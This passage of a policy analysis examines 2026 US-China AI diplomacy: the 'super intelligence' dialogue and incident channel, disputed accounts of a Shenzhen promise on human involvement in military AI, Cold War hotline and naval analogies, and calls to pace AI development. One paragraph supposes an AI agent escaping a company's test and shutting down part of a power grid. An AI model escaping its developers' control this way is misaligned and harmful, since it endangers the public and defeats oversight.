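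Pete Hegseth was the first US defence secretary to accompany a president to China, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*. He spoke with the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, at a banquet but does not seem to have met him separately. CSIS thought this was probably because Washington avoids treating Dong as Hegseth's counterpart. This protocol matters for AI because the armed forces would have to carry out any promise about weapons.

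### Two accounts of the September agreement

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Both governments then published lists of results, the American one in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American wording in the table comes from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

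| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two versions are so close that officials must have negotiated the wording together. They differ mainly over the name of the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI. The Chinese list uses "AI" and doesn't mention such an agreement. The term could cause confusion, because most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people and would not call an accident with an ordinary chatbot a superintelligence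 incident.

The Chinese list, where AI is the seventh of eight items, doesn't define an incident either. Berkowitz found it unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

Chinese officials described the result more warmly than the text did. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the leaders had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the White House talks, Xi told Trump that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and Trump agreed that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. Two days later, Trump publicly rejected combining the two countries' efforts.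 The headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasted Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an important agreement on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carried Reuters' report, he described it in more than one way:

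- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are very different promises. If humans must take part in any military decision, a drone can't choose its own target, which comes close to a ban on autonomous weapons. If the rule applies only to launching major operations, a general could order an attack and then let thousands of drones pick their targets. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since a person who glances at a screen and presses a button is involved.

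The narrowest promise is the most likely. It is consistent with the American position in Geneva that same week, where US diplomats were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. It would also require both armed forces to give up almost nothing, because neither has much reason to let software start a war.

China's published accounts don't confirm any of the three. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi recommended that the two countries communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. His recommendation did not mention the military. Xinhua's longer account in Chinese adds that Trump wanted more cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence. Both versions record an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations in general, but none on military AI.

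Such accounts leave a lot out, so Bessent may well be right about what Xi accepted. But in 2024 anyone could check that two official statements matched, while the only detailed evidence for Shenzhen comes from one side, in a television interview with Bessent, the US Treasury secretary.

Other descriptions of the meeting are even less clear. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported that Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together. That would go much further than a promise about military operations. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that appears in neither of Xinhua's accounts. The phrase may paraphrase something Trump told reporters, and it is safer to treat it that way until either government publishes a text.

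The two governments have also been slow to carry out their September promises. As of 5 December, neither seems to have announced that the AI dialogue had met in November or that the incident channel was working. Their militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but there is no public sign that they have signed it. The two governments can evidently start a mechanism quickly when both want it badly enough. Their Board of Trade, set up to discuss tariffs, began operating during the week of the September summit, Wu reported.

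Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They will probably decide on the tariff cuts and the trade truce there, according to AsiaOne. Discussion of AI will have to share the meeting's time with those decisions and with disputes over AI chips and export controls. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that these disputes were still unresolved after Shenzhen.

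### The hotline and the navies

Some people have compared the AI incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which has always been a text link. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter line. They chose text because it gives leaders time to think and translators time to translate accurately.

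The line proved useful in the Middle East war of June 1967, when Israel attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American warplanes were flying towards the area. Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken the planes for an intervention in the war.

The 1963 agreement did not specify which events required a message. The United States and the Soviet Union took eight years to deal with part of that problem. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, and to give warning of some missile tests. The AI channel would need a similar list to be much use.

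The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a more physical danger. American and Soviet ships used to harass each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships. The navies also agreed to exchange information about incidents and review the agreement every year. Dangerous encounters became less common, though they didn't stop.

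| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Any crisis | Dangerous behaviour by ships and aircraft | AI "incidents", so far undefined |
| What it requires | A working link | Specific conduct, reports, yearly reviews | A communication channel |
| Time to start | Ten weeks | In force on signature | Not known to be working after ten weeks |
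| Limits on weapons | None | None | None |

The dates are only weak evidence that these agreements led to the arms control that followed. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came seven weeks after the hotline agreement, but the governments had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban crisis gave them a reason to conclude both. The naval agreement and the first treaty limiting missile defences came a day apart, at the same summit. The United States and the Soviet Union never went on to limit the number of their surface warships. Talks about accidents and talks about limits tend to make progress at the same time, but these cases don't show that one leads to the other.

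China's record with such arrangements is also less encouraging than the Soviet one. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a direct line. The two militaries had agreed in 2014 on voluntary rules for encounters at sea and in the air, but the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. China blames American surveillance flights near its coast.

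AI incidents are also harder to clear up than near-collisions at sea, where the two captains already know most of the facts. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese company's test and shuts down part of an American power grid. Washington might take this for an attack by the Chinese government. A prompt message from Beijing could prevent retaliation, but Beijing would first have to find out what had happened and then admit it, which would also reveal what the model could do.

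### How a channel could support a later limit

In the repeated game used in earlier sections, one violation ends cooperation for good, so an accident that looks like cheating does a lot of harm. Let *ε* be the chance of such a false alarm in each round. With the payoffs of the first table, restraint holds only if

*w*(1 − *ε*) ≥ 0.5.

If false alarms occur in 20% of rounds, each government must put a weight *w* of at least 0.625 on the next round. If a channel for clearing up false alarms cuts that to 5%, about 0.53 is enough. Some pairs of governments could then keep a limit that would otherwise collapse.

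This works only if each side believes the other's explanations. A government caught cheating would also say it was an accident, so a channel with no way to verify such claims could make cheating easier to excuse. The channel would help most alongside the kind of monitoring that neither government has accepted.

### Calls for a deal on pace

People who build AI have been asking for more than a hotline. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In this kind of development, AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September.

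Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has claimed that one page would be enough for an international deal. Earlier agreements give this some support. The 2015 hacking promise was one sentence, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty has only five articles. But the test ban needed no inspectors, and the draft protocol that would have sent inspectors to biological laboratories ran to about 210 pages. One page could contain a promise to slow down, but probably not rules on which training runs count, who may inspect them, and what happens if somebody cheats.

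Sceptics of arms control argue that the United States would keep a one-page deal and China would not. Sacks thinks AI companies can slow down without a deal. Trump thinks a deal would hurt them, although the heads of several of the largest were asking for a slowdown.

Altman's view is more plausible if he means that a short text could come first. Two leaders could agree on a one-page statement that they want a limit and leave the rest to their officials. This would at least show whether they want the same thing. But it would not slow anyone down in the meantime, and companies that have called for a pause could find it convenient to wait for a treaty.

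### Whether direct talks lead to wider agreements

Agreements between two rivals have sometimes become multilateral treaties. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. The two superpowers had done most of the drafting, but countries without nuclear weapons demanded changes in return for signing and won some, including an article that obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament.

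In a more recent example, Obama and Xi agreed in June 2013 to work together on reducing hydrofluorocarbons, climate-warming gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Three years later, nearly 200 countries adopted binding cuts in Kigali, Rwanda. China accepted them in 2021, and the US Senate approved them in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. This is about the best evidence that a modest bilateral understanding can end in a binding multilateral limit that both countries accept.

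But the gases were an easier subject than AI because chemical companies could sell substitutes, neither army depended on the old products, and countries could amend an existing, respected treaty on the ozone layer. A promise not to help terrorists build biological weapons with AI might follow the same route, but a cap on frontier training has none of these advantages.

Direct talks also appear to be replacing wider ones. The United States cut back the G20's agenda and came to see the Miami summit mainly as a setting for Trump's meeting with Xi, according to sources quoted in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026). The G20 turned the 2015 hacking promise into a multilateral one. If its December summit centers on negotiations between two members, it will be harder to do the same for AI.

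Neither government has asked other countries to join the AI dialogue or to endorse what Bessent announced. The talks of 2024 to 2026 look more like a substitute for multilateral rules than an early version of them, although this could change quickly if the two leaders published a text.

### What other countries lose

Countries left out of direct talks lose their say over the wording. They also lose the right to complain if either government breaks a promise, because a promise between Washington and Beijing creates no duty to anyone else. They may not even learn what was promised. The UN Charter requires governments to register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them, but this requirement does not cover political understandings.

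The incident channel has the same weakness. If a Chinese or American model disrupted hospitals in Brazil, the two governments could discuss it for days without telling Brazil. Most countries run their AI on American or Chinese technology, so many incidents will probably happen outside the two countries.

The three-way declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen on the day of the AI talks gave other governments more reason to worry. It called for UN reform and did not mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran, according to The Korea Times. Croucher (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the three men agreed on little except that none of them should answer to anyone, including courts and countries without a UN veto. This reading is harsh, and smaller countries do benefit if the nuclear powers talk to each other. Brazil or Germany would gain more from a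 Chinese-American exchange that prevented one mistaken retaliation than from many UN resolutions.

Smaller countries have some bargaining power. They buy AI services and host data centres, and some supply equipment that chipmakers can't easily replace. The only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, for example, is Dutch. A limit on compute that left out such countries would be easier to evade, so Washington and Beijing would eventually need their help to enforce it. That gives the two governments a reason to bring other countries into a deal on compute, but hardly any reason to bring them into a promise about American and Chinese armed forces.
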